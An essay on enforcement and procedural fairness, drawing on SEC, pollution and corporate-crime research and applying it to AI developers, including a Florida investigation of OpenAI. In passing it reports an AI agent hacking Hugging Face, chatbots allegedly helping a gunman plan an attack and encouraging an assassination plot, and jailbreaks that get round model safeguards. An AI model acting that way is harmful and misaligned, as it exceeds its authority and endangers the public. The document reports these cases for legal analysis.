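Financial enforcement in the United States provides a different kind of evidence, because companies under the same law do not all face the same scrutiny. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the American stock market, has offices in a few cities, and its staff regard travel as a real cost. *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?* (Kedia and Rajgopal, 2011) examines whether companies far from an SEC office cheat more. It compares the locations of 331 companies that had to correct their published accounts between 1997 and mid-2002, lowering their reported profits, with those of about 11,400 other listed companies.

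Counties more than 100 kilometers from an SEC office were three and a half times more likely to have such a correction. Forty-nine percent of the counties with the fewest corrections relative to their number of listed companies were within 100 kilometers of an office, compared with 27% of the counties with the most.

The data include only misreporting that was later corrected. Corrections were rarer near SEC offices, the opposite of the pattern that would appear if the SEC simply caught more cheats there. It is harder to rule out that distance reflects something else, such as the kind of industry that grows up far from Washington and New York. Kedia and Rajgopal controlled for several features of each county, and got similar results when they also counted the SEC's smaller district offices, including the one in San Francisco.

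Kedia and Rajgopal offer two explanations for why companies near an SEC office are less likely to misstate their accounts. These companies may know more about what the SEC is looking for, partly because they hire its former staff. Or the SEC may prefer cases that cost less to investigate, which puts nearby companies at greater risk. Among companies that had corrected their accounts, the SEC was more likely to investigate those nearby, but the evidence as a whole fits both explanations. The distinction matters for the choice between the enforcement-first and procedural-fairness approaches. If companies cheat because they misjudge the rules, clear guidance is an inexpensive remedy, and the procedural-fairness approach already recommends it. If they cheat because nobody is watching, the regulator needs more staff.

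Their measure of past enforcement is similarly ambiguous. Counties where the SEC had brought more cases before 1997 had fewer corrections afterwards. General deterrence could explain this, or the SEC may already have caught the local cheats.

The SEC upgraded its district offices to regional offices in 2007. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When the SEC Watches More Closely, Do Companies Take Fewer Risks?* reports that companies affected by the change afterwards took fewer risks than others and spent less on research. The effect was stronger in companies that had reduced their earnings manipulation more. Closer supervision seems to have reduced legitimate risk-taking along with earnings manipulation.

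Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019) studied a cleaner case in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* Investment advisers recommend stocks and funds to clients and are legally required to put their clients' interests first. In January 2012, the Dodd-Frank Act moved advisers who managed between $25 million and $100 million from SEC oversight to state regulators. The advisers' legal duties stayed the same. Congress made the change to free the SEC to deal with hedge funds, not because of how these advisers were behaving.

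After smaller investment advisers moved from SEC to state supervision, client complaints against them rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year relative to complaints against larger advisers, whom the SEC still supervised. That is 30 to 40% of the usual complaint rate. The increase was greatest in states whose regulators had fewer staff, lower salaries and slower budget growth, among advisers farther from the regulator, and among those who already had complaints against them.

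Complaints rose most where the new regulators were weakest, which is the opposite of what should have happened if those regulators had been better at encouraging people to complain. New York and Wyoming advisers of the same size, who stayed with the SEC, saw no comparable rise. Advisers who later grew large enough to return to the SEC received fewer complaints. Charoenwong and colleagues nevertheless call the size of the effect "suggestive", because the SEC may have supervised its remaining advisers better once it had fewer of them. The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size, and it shows that a rule can become much less effective while its text stays the same.

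### Larger fines or likelier ones

In Becker's model, the size and probability of a fine are interchangeable, but the previous studies mostly vary the probability. Evidence on size is thinner. Shimshack and Ward repeated their analysis using dollar amounts and found that a 10% larger fine reduced violations by only about 1%, while one additional fine reduced them by about 60%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because they used the logarithm of the fine, which always gives the first few dollars more weight than later ones. They also cite Stafford's work on hazardous waste, in which violations fell after the government raised the maximum penalty. Size therefore seems to matter, though the mills responded more to whether anyone was fined at all.

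The simple deterrence model does not easily explain why such small fines changed the mills' behavior. Fines averaged $48,000 and very few violations led to one, which is too little to change a large mill's calculations. Shimshack and Ward suggest that a fine brings other harms, such as bad publicity or worse relations with the regulator. Mills may also have feared that the next fine would be larger.

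Fines are the smaller cost of environmental enforcement for companies. The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* reports that the EPA's actions in the 2011 fiscal year required companies to invest about $19 billion in pollution control, more than a hundred times the $168 million they had to pay in fines. An order to change a firm's practices can therefore be a heavier sanction than a fine, even though it looks milder.

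For fines to deter, firms must also have some idea of what they will pay. Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, could explain very little of why one polluter paid more than another. Company size made no significant difference, so large companies did not seem to get lighter penalties. Securities enforcement may be different. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement* (2015) describes research suggesting that the SEC is more lenient with large employers because governments want to protect jobs. Kedia and Rajgopal, however, found that among companies that had corrected their accounts, the SEC went after the larger ones. The evidence does not settle whether a government would be lenient with a very large AI developer.

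Large firms may also respond to different enforcement measures than smaller firms do. *When and why do plants comply?* (2005) studied air pollution at 116 American pulp and paper mills between 1979 and 1990. It found that enforcement increased compliance overall, but that mills belonging to larger firms responded less to inspections than other mills did, and more to other enforcement actions.

Deterrence does not account for all the compliance in the data. Just over half of the mills Shimshack and Ward studied never exceeded their pollution limits in nine years, although the chance of a fine was tiny. *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, a survey of research on pollution, taxes and workplace safety, concludes that traditional enforcement has important deterrent effects but that deterrence cannot fully explain how firms behave.

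### Which victims the market notices

A firm that breaks the law can lose more from damage to its reputation than from legal penalties. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined the 585 companies that the SEC pursued for misrepresenting their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. Reputational losses, meaning the fall in the value of a company's future business from lower sales and higher contracting and borrowing costs, were more than 7.5 times as large.

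A University of Washington study found that for each dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus an average of $3.08 more. Legal penalties made up 36 cents of the additional loss, and lost reputation $2.71. The reputational share is what remains after subtracting the other losses, so it includes any the study overlooked. The SEC also probably chose the worst cases. Even with a good deal of error, though, the reputational loss would still be larger than the legal penalties.

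In a 2005 companion study of environmental violations, by contrast, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found that companies lost only about as much market value as they faced in legal penalties. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, describes the method. The researchers collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, measured how the company's share price moved over the two days around the first press report, and compared the loss with the fines, which they could document for 148 of the cases. Investors expected the company to pay its fine and then carry on much as before. When other researchers repeated the analysis with more recent violations, they again found no significant loss of reputation, and legal penalties had shrunk relative to the companies' value.

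The most likely reason for the difference is that the two offenses harm different people. Accounting fraud deceives investors and lenders, who deal with the company and can demand better terms or leave. A paper mill's pollution harms people downstream, most of whom are not its customers, and the customers get the same paper as before.

Publicity is a poor explanation for why the paper mills reacted so strongly to small fines. If investors expected no loss of business, the mills were more likely worried about what the regulator would do next.

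An AI developer can harm both its customers and outsiders. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice hurts customers, who may leave. An agent that breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, hurts an outsider. If investors treat such a break-in as they treat pollution, the developer will lose little beyond the legal penalty. It will probably lose more, because a business that uses AI agents may fear that its own systems will be next, while a buyer of paper has no reason to fear the mill's waste.

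Customers do not always punish those who harm them. Charoenwong and colleagues found that complaints rose mainly against advisers with less sophisticated clients. They also cite a finding that 44% of brokers who lost their jobs for misconduct were working in the industry again within a year. Chatbot users are in much the same position as small investors with a bad adviser, since they cannot easily tell whether the product is safe until something goes wrong.

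### From two hundred mills to a few laboratories

A regulator of the most advanced AI will depend heavily on the reports developers file. Given the Norwegian figures, it should probably re-run some of the tests itself or send someone to watch them, and treat the filed reports as a minimum estimate of the problems.

Distance from the regulator may also matter, even with video calls. Kedia and Rajgopal argue that information about prices and published rules spreads easily over long distances, but that vaguer knowledge, such as when an aggressive practice becomes unacceptable, spreads mainly through personal contact. Employees near a regulator are also more likely to know that it exists and to report their suspicions to it. A regulator in Brussels, much more than 100 kilometers from a laboratory in California, could open an office near the laboratory, but its staff might come to share the views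 of the people they regulate.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns rare disasters. Economists can measure deterrence at paper mills because mills exceed their limits often and by small amounts. No comparable record exists for breaches that happen once in ten years and do enormous damage. The nuclear industry is closer to that case, since it has few, complicated plants and fears a single terrible accident. Telle cites a 1989 study by Feinstein of safety audits by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which detected no specific deterrence. This is a single old result, and nuclear operators may already have been as careful as they knew how to be. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the two-thirds reduction at the mills would recur in a safety-critical industry.

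General deterrence could be stronger among AI developers than among the mills. Each developer would hear of a rival's fine within hours, and since regulators have hardly any record with these companies, developers would learn a great deal from the first few sanctions. But the mills knew what the fined mill had done. Its permit set a numerical limit, its own report showed that it had exceeded that limit, and Shimshack and Ward note that truly accidental violations were unusual. The chance of a wrongful sanction, q in the previous section's model, was therefore close to zero, and every fine on a neighbor was a reason to comply. Under a vaguer AI rule, if a regulator fines one laboratory for something that the others do not recognize as a breach, the others learn that the regulator is willing to fine, but not how to avoid being fined themselves.

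## Criminal liability for regulatory offences

The fines in most of these studies were civil. Some breaches of regulation are also crimes, for which prosecutors have to prove more than in a civil case, but a conviction can do the firm more damage. Crimes normally require a guilty mind, which a company does not have. American law deals with this by treating employees' intentions as the company's own and, for some offences, by not requiring a guilty mind.

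### How companies and managers become guilty

The Supreme Court approved the first method in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), where a railroad's employees had given illegal rebates on sugar shipments. Under the rule that grew out of the case, a company commits a federal crime if an employee commits it in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the company had forbidden it. In 1972, a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels because a purchasing agent in Portland, Oregon, had threatened a supplier with a loss of business, although his superiors had told him not to. If one of Tarn's engineers forged a test report to save the release date, Tarn could be guilty even if every director had forbidden it. This rule may discourage companies from looking for their own crimes.

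English law has traditionally been narrower, holding a company guilty only if someone senior enough to represent its "controlling mind and will" had the necessary intent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that this limits the search for intent to a few directors and senior managers. Parliament began widening the rule in 2023, starting with economic crimes such as fraud.

The second method is strict liability. The US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 makes it a crime to ship adulterated or misbranded food or drugs, even if nobody knew about the defect. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them under its own label. After some of its shipments broke the law, a jury convicted him but could not agree on a verdict for the company. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four,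 because the offence covered everybody with "a responsible share" in the shipment. Justice Frankfurter admitted that this could be hard on individuals, but he thought Congress had preferred to put the risk on people who could at least find out what they were selling, rather than on customers who could not. He trusted prosecutors, judges and juries to decide who had a "responsible share".

*United States v. Park* (1975) clarified the test. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to Park about them, and found more when they returned a few months later. Park said that he had delegated the problem to people he trusted. The jury convicted him, the judge fined him $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Under what lawyers call the responsible-corporate-officer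 doctrine, prosecutors had to show only that Park's position gave him the authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. Showing that he was powerless to prevent it would have been a defence.

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, managers can be imprisoned as well as fined. Jack and Peter DeCoster, a father and son, controlled an Iowa egg company whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010. Each received three months in prison, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016, although prosecutors had not shown that either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

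Before prosecutors could use the doctrine in its strict form against the head of an AI laboratory, a legislature would probably have to create an offence that needs no guilty mind, as Congress did for food and drugs. The doctrine would fit a failure to run hacking tests quite well, because Tarn's chief executive could almost certainly have delayed the release until somebody ran them, and so could not plead powerlessness. It fits an unpredictable model less well, because she might have had complete authority over the company and still been unable to stop the model misbehaving.

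### What a criminal trial protects

A company prosecuted in a criminal court gets most of the protections that advocates of the procedural-fairness approach want. Prosecutors must prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt, to a jury if the offence is serious, before any punishment begins. In *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled that a jury must also find any fact that raises the maximum fine. The judge in that case had decided himself how many days a gas company had stored mercury without a permit, and the law allowed a fine of $50,000 for each day. The rule does not apply to Florida's civil suit against OpenAI, where the total penalty depends on what counts as one violation.

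Companies still get less protection than people do. An American company has no privilege against self-incrimination, so it must hand over records that could help convict it. Proof beyond reasonable doubt protects a defendant only on the points that the prosecutor has to prove. At Park's trial, nobody seriously disputed that there were rodents, and the prosecutor did not have to prove that Park knew about them or had been careless, so the high standard of proof gave him very little protection. A strict-liability offence can therefore follow fair procedures in court and still have much the same effect as an enforcement-first approach.

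The usual justification for such offences is that they do little harm to the person convicted. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), Justice Jackson observed that the penalties were commonly small and that conviction did no grave damage to the offender's reputation. This reasoning fits Park's fine but is hard to apply to an offence that could close a company. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Court treated a severe penalty as a reason to presume that Congress meant to require prosecutors to prove a guilty mind.

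### Whether prosecution deters, and whom it reaches

Evidence that criminal punishment deters companies is weak. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, compared new laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory measures such as inspections, and combinations of these. Laws and punitive sanctions by themselves had little reliable effect on offending. Studies of several measures used together more often found a significant reduction, among both individuals and companies. Simpson and colleagues found the results inconsistent and asked for more rigorous studies.

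Their review does not show that prosecution is useless, because prosecutions of companies are rare, which makes any effect hard to detect, and research on punitive sanctions covers fines as well as prison. It does suggest that a legislature should expect little from creating a new offence if nobody inspects. This agrees with the Gujarat experiment, in which the regulator's power to close a plant had little effect on plants that never expected the regulator to use it.

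Defenders of criminal enforcement answer the fairness objection by pointing to how prosecutors behave. In *Prosecutorial Discretion and Environmental Crime*, Uhlmann (2014), a former head of the US Justice Department's environmental crimes section, examined federal pollution prosecutions from 2005 to 2010. He looked for four aggravating factors: significant harm, deception, repeated violations, and operating outside the regulatory system, for instance without a permit. More than nine in ten cases had at least one. On this evidence, prosecutors do not generally pursue honest firms for technical violations, even though the statutes might let them.

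Uhlmann, however, studied the cases that prosecutors brought, so his figures cannot show how many equally bad cases they ignored. Those prosecutors had also had decades to develop a shared sense of what a serious pollution crime looks like. A prosecutor handling one of the first AI cases has no such shared sense to follow, and a firm has no right to the prosecutor's restraint.

### Arthur Andersen and the settlements that followed

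People who fear the effects of corporate prosecution usually cite Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In March 2002 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of the firm for destroying documents about its client Enron, an energy company that had collapsed the previous year. A jury convicted Andersen in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States. In 2005, when the firm had effectively ceased to exist, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge's instructions let the jury convict without finding that anyone knew they were doing wrong.

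Andersen had a jury trial and an appeal, which eventually corrected a legal mistake. The correction came too late because the accusation and the first verdict had already damaged the firm. Some of the damage came from Enron itself, since clients were already leaving over it before the indictment.

Markoff (2013) doubted that the Andersen case was typical. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, he traced the publicly traded companies convicted in federal court between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of its conviction. This is strong evidence that a conviction does not normally destroy a large company, but weaker evidence about what would happen if prosecutors charged more freely, because they had probably spared the companies they thought most fragile. Andersen was also a partnership whose business depended on trust and a license to audit.

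An AI developer is somewhere between Andersen and the companies Markoff counted. Like a manufacturer, it has products that customers will still want after a conviction. But a developer that sells to the US government could suffer before trial, since an official can suspend it from new contracts based on an indictment alone.

After Andersen's collapse, prosecutors increasingly settled with large companies. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the prosecutor files a charge but promises to drop it after a few years if the company pays, cooperates and reforms, sometimes under an outside monitor. Under a non-prosecution agreement, the prosecutor files no charge at all. Both let the government impose a large sanction without the risk of destroying the company.

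Supporters of both approaches have reason to object to these agreements. Those who want firm enforcement complain that rich companies pay to avoid conviction while their managers go free. Garrett (2014), in *Too Big to Jail*, found that prosecutors had charged no individual in about two-thirds of these agreements. Those who want fair procedure complain that nobody tests the evidence, because a company that fears indictment will sign almost anything. Arlen (2016), in *Prosecuting Beyond the Rule of Law*, objected that prosecutors use the agreements to impose new duties on particular firms with little outside control. Judges offer little help, and in *United States v. Fokker Services* (2016) a federal appeals court ruled that a trial judge could not reject an agreement for being too lenient.

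The Boeing case shows how far this can go when the government needs the company. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to defer a charge that it had deceived the aviation regulator about the 737 MAX, two of which had crashed, killing 346 people. In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, a judge rejected the terms, and the department replaced the plea with a non-prosecution agreement. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025, though he made clear that he did not think the deal served the public. A government that relies on a few AI developers could easily end up in the same position, threatening a conviction it does not really want.

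### The federal order against overcriminalization

The American federal government has meanwhile turned against criminal enforcement of regulations. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, which begins by complaining that nobody knows how many federal regulations carry criminal penalties. It describes strict-liability offences as "generally disfavored". Under the order, prosecution is most appropriate for people who know what a rule requires and deliberately break it, causing or risking substantial public harm. In other cases, the order tells agencies to consider civil enforcement first.

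The order gave agencies a year, until May 2026, to list every regulation they enforce that carries a criminal penalty and the state of mind each offence requires. Agencies must send any proposed strict-liability offence through the stricter White House review reserved for significant rules. They also had to publish the factors they weigh before referring a case to prosecutors, including the harm, the gain, and whether the person had specialized knowledge of the industry. Many did so in the summer of 2025.

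An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Trump's did not change the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, so courts can still apply the Park doctrine even if federal officials use it less. The order also excludes enforcement related to national security, a label the government could apply to many rules on advanced AI. It does not bind the states, where the first criminal investigation of an AI developer over a chatbot's part in a killing began.

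### Offences for AI agents

An AI agent that hires people or writes code can contribute to a crime that nobody intended. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers whether the user, the agent, the developer or a hired helper would be guilty in each of five situations, from an agent that exceeds its user's instructions to a network of agents that direct one another. Of the 20 combinations of party and situation, guilt is clear in only one, where a user deliberately tells an agent to commit a crime. In ten, guilt depends on proving knowledge, intent or negligence, and in nine the party is not liable.

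For the worst cases, the paper proposes a strict-liability offence for developers whose agents cause systemic risk, meaning large and possibly irreversible harm to whole societies, economies or infrastructure. The proposal draws on chemical pollution law, under which a company can be guilty because its chemicals reached a river, whatever it intended. The offence is meant to make developers more vigilant and place the risk on the businesses that profit from it.

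The proposal is less strict than it first appears, because it would hold developers responsible "on the basis of not putting in place proper safeguards". A court would then have to decide which safeguards were proper, which is close to asking whether the developer was careless. The paper itself notes that, after more than twenty years of research, developers still cannot prevent jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get around a model's safeguards. If the offence really needs no fault, a careful developer might therefore be almost as likely to be convicted as a careless one. In the deterrence model, p and q would be close together, so the offence would do little to reward care. It might still discourage companies from releasing such agents at all, which some supporters may want, but a legislature could do that more honestly with a licensing rule or a ban.

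The offence is also hard to define. A warehouse either has rodents or does not, but two experts may disagree about whether an agent has endangered "society", and people should not have to guess whether they have committed a crime. A narrower offence, such as releasing a model without running a test required by law, would avoid most of these objections. It would punish something the developer controls, before anybody got hurt, but it would miss dangers the test does not cover.

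If a user caused the harm by jailbreaking the model, the developer would probably argue that the user broke the chain of causation. The paper would allow this defense only if the jailbreak was sophisticated, so that companies could not leave their safeguards weak and then blame the user.

### Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

Florida is investigating whether an AI developer is criminally liable under existing law. On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with murder and said they would seek the death penalty. On April 9, 2026, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced on X an investigation of OpenAI, as Fabbro (2026) reported in *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. The investigation became criminal on April 21, after prosecutors read Ikner's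 conversations with ChatGPT.

Uthmeier's theory is that OpenAI may have been an accomplice. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits or attempts it. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026).

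The details of the conversations come largely from a lawsuit that the widow of one victim filed in May. According to PPC Land, she alleges that Ikner had more than 200 exchanges with ChatGPT, and that it told him when the student union was busiest and how many casualties would attract national news coverage. OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman Kate Waters said that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage anything illegal, and that the company had volunteered information to the police (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*).

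Waters disputed whether ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman. In some legal systems, proving that it did would be the easier part of a prosecutor's case. English courts have found that very slight encouragement is enough. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* recounts the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot that he meant to assassinate the Queen. It replied, "That's very wise." The judge thought the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he went ahead.

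Intent is the greater obstacle. Florida courts instruct juries that an accomplice must have consciously intended the crime. ChatGPT is not a legal person and cannot have criminal intent. It is not an employee either, so the rule that made Hilton Hotels guilty does not obviously apply to its answers. Uthmeier would then have to find at least one person at OpenAI who wanted the shooting to happen. Nothing public suggests that anyone there knew of Ikner's plan. OpenAI has told a federal court, in a suit by another plaintiff, that it could not have known, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

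The subpoena suggests that prosecutors are looking at the company's conduct more broadly. They asked for every policy and training document since March 2024 on users who threaten to harm themselves or others and on reporting possible crimes to the police, with the date of each change. They also asked for organization charts on three dates and a list of everybody who worked on ChatGPT. These records could show that managers knew of a danger and did little about it, which might support a charge based on recklessness but would fall far short of showing intent to murder. Australian courts have gone further than most in inferring a company's state of mind from its systems and policies. The paper's suggestion that a poor safety culture could count as recklessness builds on their approach, but Florida has no such rule.

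Civil liability is easier to establish than criminal liability. On June 1, Uthmeier sued five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally in a state court in Highlands County. The ten counts include negligence, gross negligence, strict liability for a defective design and fraudulent misrepresentation, none of which requires proof that anyone wanted a shooting. PPC Land reports the allegation that OpenAI cut safety testing of its GPT-4o model from months to about a week to release it a day before a Google announcement, overruling staff who wanted more time. If a court accepts that allegation, it would be good evidence of carelessness. Suing Altman resembles the Park doctrine because it targets the person with authority over the company, but the civil claim carries no prison sentence.

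OpenAI described ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes, and said it was continually improving its safeguards, according to an Associated Press story carried by the radio station Rewind 94.3. The company also moved Florida's suit to federal court, arguing that it raised questions of federal law because one claim relied on a federal children's privacy statute (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The dispute over which court should hear the case took up most of the summer, and in September the federal judge sent it back to state court, finding that she had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims of this kind (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

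That same week, Uthmeier proposed a new criminal law. It would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI system that participates in a crime, including companies with practical control over its design, training or safety settings. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) lists fines, restitution to victims and court-ordered monitoring among the penalties, and CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* adds suspension in the state. In *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, Perry (2026) reports that Uthmeier conceded a company cannot be jailed. His office did not release the full text, so it is unclear whether prosecutors would have to prove fault. The proposal may mean he doubts that existing law reaches OpenAI. Even if the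 legislature passes it, the US Constitution bars Florida from applying it to conduct from 2025.

On September 28, Uthmeier applied for a temporary injunction, which a judge can grant before trial. It would stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without guardrails from a third party and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The motion relied on events well outside the original complaint, including the Hugging Face hack and reports of tens of thousands of security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Walker and Lotz (2026) noted in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm, and that OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. OpenAI replied that it wanted rules for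 the whole industry, "not just one company."

In mid-November, Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, still listed the suit and the motion as under deliberation. The criminal investigation was still open when Uthmeier proposed his new law in September, and he had announced no charges. The governor had appointed Uthmeier to fill a vacancy, and he was campaigning to keep the office in November's election. His candidacy does not make the case a bad one, but an investigation like this brings him publicity from the day he announces it, while OpenAI cannot clear its name until he charges it or drops the investigation. If the judge grants the injunction, the civil case will restrict OpenAI far more than the criminal one has, without a jury or proof beyond reasonable doubt.

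## What procedural safeguards protect, and whether they improve compliance

A jury, a strict standard of proof and a right of appeal all take time, and people defend them for three reasons. Safeguards can make decisions more accurate, so that fewer compliant firms are sanctioned. They can stop officials from punishing a firm out of spite or for political gain. They can also lead firms to see an authority as legitimate, which may make firms more willing to obey it. A safeguard need not do all three. A jury trial six years after the event will probably reveal nothing new about Tarn's test records, but it prevents the agency that accused Tarn from also judging it.

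### Fewer mistakes

The US Constitution forbids the government to take property without "due process of law", and the protection covers companies. The Supreme Court's main guide to how much process is due is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reading written medical reports, and offered him a full hearing only afterwards. The Court told judges to weigh three factors:

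1. what the person stands to lose;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help;
3. what the extra safeguard would cost the government, in money or in harm to its purpose.

The Court decided six to two that Eldridge could wait for his hearing, reasoning that doctors' reports are fairly reliable evidence and that the government would repay him in full if he won. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that the family had meanwhile lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed. Tarn could make a similar but milder complaint about its lost customers.

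The likelihood of a mistake is harder to measure than the test suggests. The two sides in *Mathews* offered figures for how often officials reversed their decisions, ranging from 3.3% of all refusals to 58.6% of those that claimants took to a hearing. The high figure overstates the error rate because people with good cases appeal more often, and the low one misses wrong refusals that nobody appealed. Any regulator of AI developers will have this problem, because an undeserved fine is likely to go unnoticed if the firm pays it to end the matter instead of asking a court to annul it.

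For Tarn, the test supports a procedure between those of the two regulators described earlier. Tarn has a lot to lose, and the evidence against it is thin. A week's notice would leave a possibly dangerous model on sale, but a telephone call would cause almost no delay and would let Tarn, if innocent, send its test report. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court required much the same for public employees facing dismissal. The employer must tell them the charge and hear their side before dismissing them, as "an initial check against mistaken decisions", and can hold the full hearing later.

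In an emergency, the government can act before giving even informal notice, such as a telephone call. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court let city inspectors seize 47 barrels of poultry they believed were rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards if the inspectors were wrong. A regulator who thinks a model is helping people hack into hospitals has at least as good an argument for acting first.

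More accurate procedures take longer, and evidence is lost in the meantime. Even if nobody alters the records after the notice arrives, staff leave and memories fade before the hearing. If the developer keeps a copy of the model, anyone with access can still run the missing hacking tests a year later, whereas a pollution regulator can't go back and sample last year's river. But delay does destroy evidence about people, such as who decided to skip the tests and why, so it does more damage to a case that requires proof of carelessness than to one under strict liability. An order to preserve the records and the model, served with the notice, would prevent some of this loss and hardly burden an innocent firm.

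### An independent judge

The case for an outside judge rests more on distrust of officials than on accuracy, since an expert agency might reach more accurate decisions than a jury. Officials may want to please a minister, win an election or justify a long investigation.

American law has recently moved toward outside judges and then part of the way back. The SEC accused a hedge fund manager, George Jarkesy, of fraud, tried him before an in-house judge, and fined him and his firm $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that he had a right to a jury. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Constitution preserves jury trial for the kinds of case that English common-law courts used to hear, and the Court treated the remedy as the best guide to whether a case is of that kind. Penalties meant to punish were a remedy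 of those courts, and securities fraud closely resembles the old common-law claim of fraud.

Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling threatened more than 200 statutes under which agencies impose penalties. The Court reduced that threat in June 2026, in a case about fines the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had imposed on four telephone companies for mishandling customers' location data, including $57 million for AT&T and $80 million for T-Mobile. The Court upheld the system eight to one because the FCC cannot collect such a fine. A company that refuses to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department sues and proves the case to a jury, which gives the FCC's findings no weight. An agency may therefore announce a fine first, as long as nobody has to pay before a trial.

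This arrangement protects firms but takes a long time. Newspapers exposed the misuse of location data in 2018, the FCC issued its fines in 2024, and the Justice Department has five years from such an order to sue. Interest does not accrue while the company waits. At the 10% return assumed for Tarn, AT&T's $57 million fine, paid five years late, would be worth about $35 million in present value. The SEC's in-house proceeding against Jarkesy was no quicker, lasting from 2013 to 2020.

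The protection from politics is also incomplete. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Justice Department could decline to sue even when the agency has found a breach. The department answers to the president more directly than an independent commission traditionally has, so the jury requirement gives a politically favored firm another chance to avoid a penalty. The companies in the FCC case had all paid their penalties. They argued that no carrier wants to defy its main regulator, but the Court found this pressure no worse than that on a criminal defendant to plead guilty.

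It is uncertain how far these rulings would apply to AI developers. A federal fine for lying to customers about a model's safety closely resembles a penalty for fraud, so *Jarkesy* would probably apply. A fine for skipping a required hacking test has no obvious common-law equivalent, and the Court has let agencies decide some such cases themselves. This jury right does not bind the states, and it covers penalties but generally not orders to stop doing something, which judges have always issued without a jury. A developer could therefore have a right to a jury when facing a modest fine but not when facing an order to take its only model off the market.

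It is also unclear whether in-house judges are biased. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2015 that the SEC had won against 90% of defendants before its own judges over about four and a half years, compared with 69% in federal court. But the SEC chose which cases went to each forum. *Are the SEC's Administrative Law Judges Biased?* (2017), by the law professor Urska Velikonja, examined the outcomes and found no robust evidence of bias.

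Under the European Convention on Human Rights, anyone facing a criminal charge has the right to an independent tribunal. Governments could avoid this requirement by calling a punishment something else, so the European Court of Human Rights set out three criteria for deciding whether a charge is criminal. It did so in *Engel and Others v. the Netherlands* (1976), a case about five Dutch conscripts disciplined by the army. The criteria are the charge's label in national law, the nature of the offence, and the severity of the possible penalty. The label counts least, so a heavy regulatory fine can be "criminal" even if no prosecutor was involved.

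The right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights does not stop agencies from fining companies, as long as a court can afterwards review the whole decision, including the facts and the amount of the fine. *Menarini v. Italy* (2011) concerned a €6 million fine that Italy's competition authority imposed on a company for fixing the price of diabetes tests. The European Court of Human Rights agreed that the fine was criminal in nature but found no violation, because the company could challenge it before judges with full power to review it.

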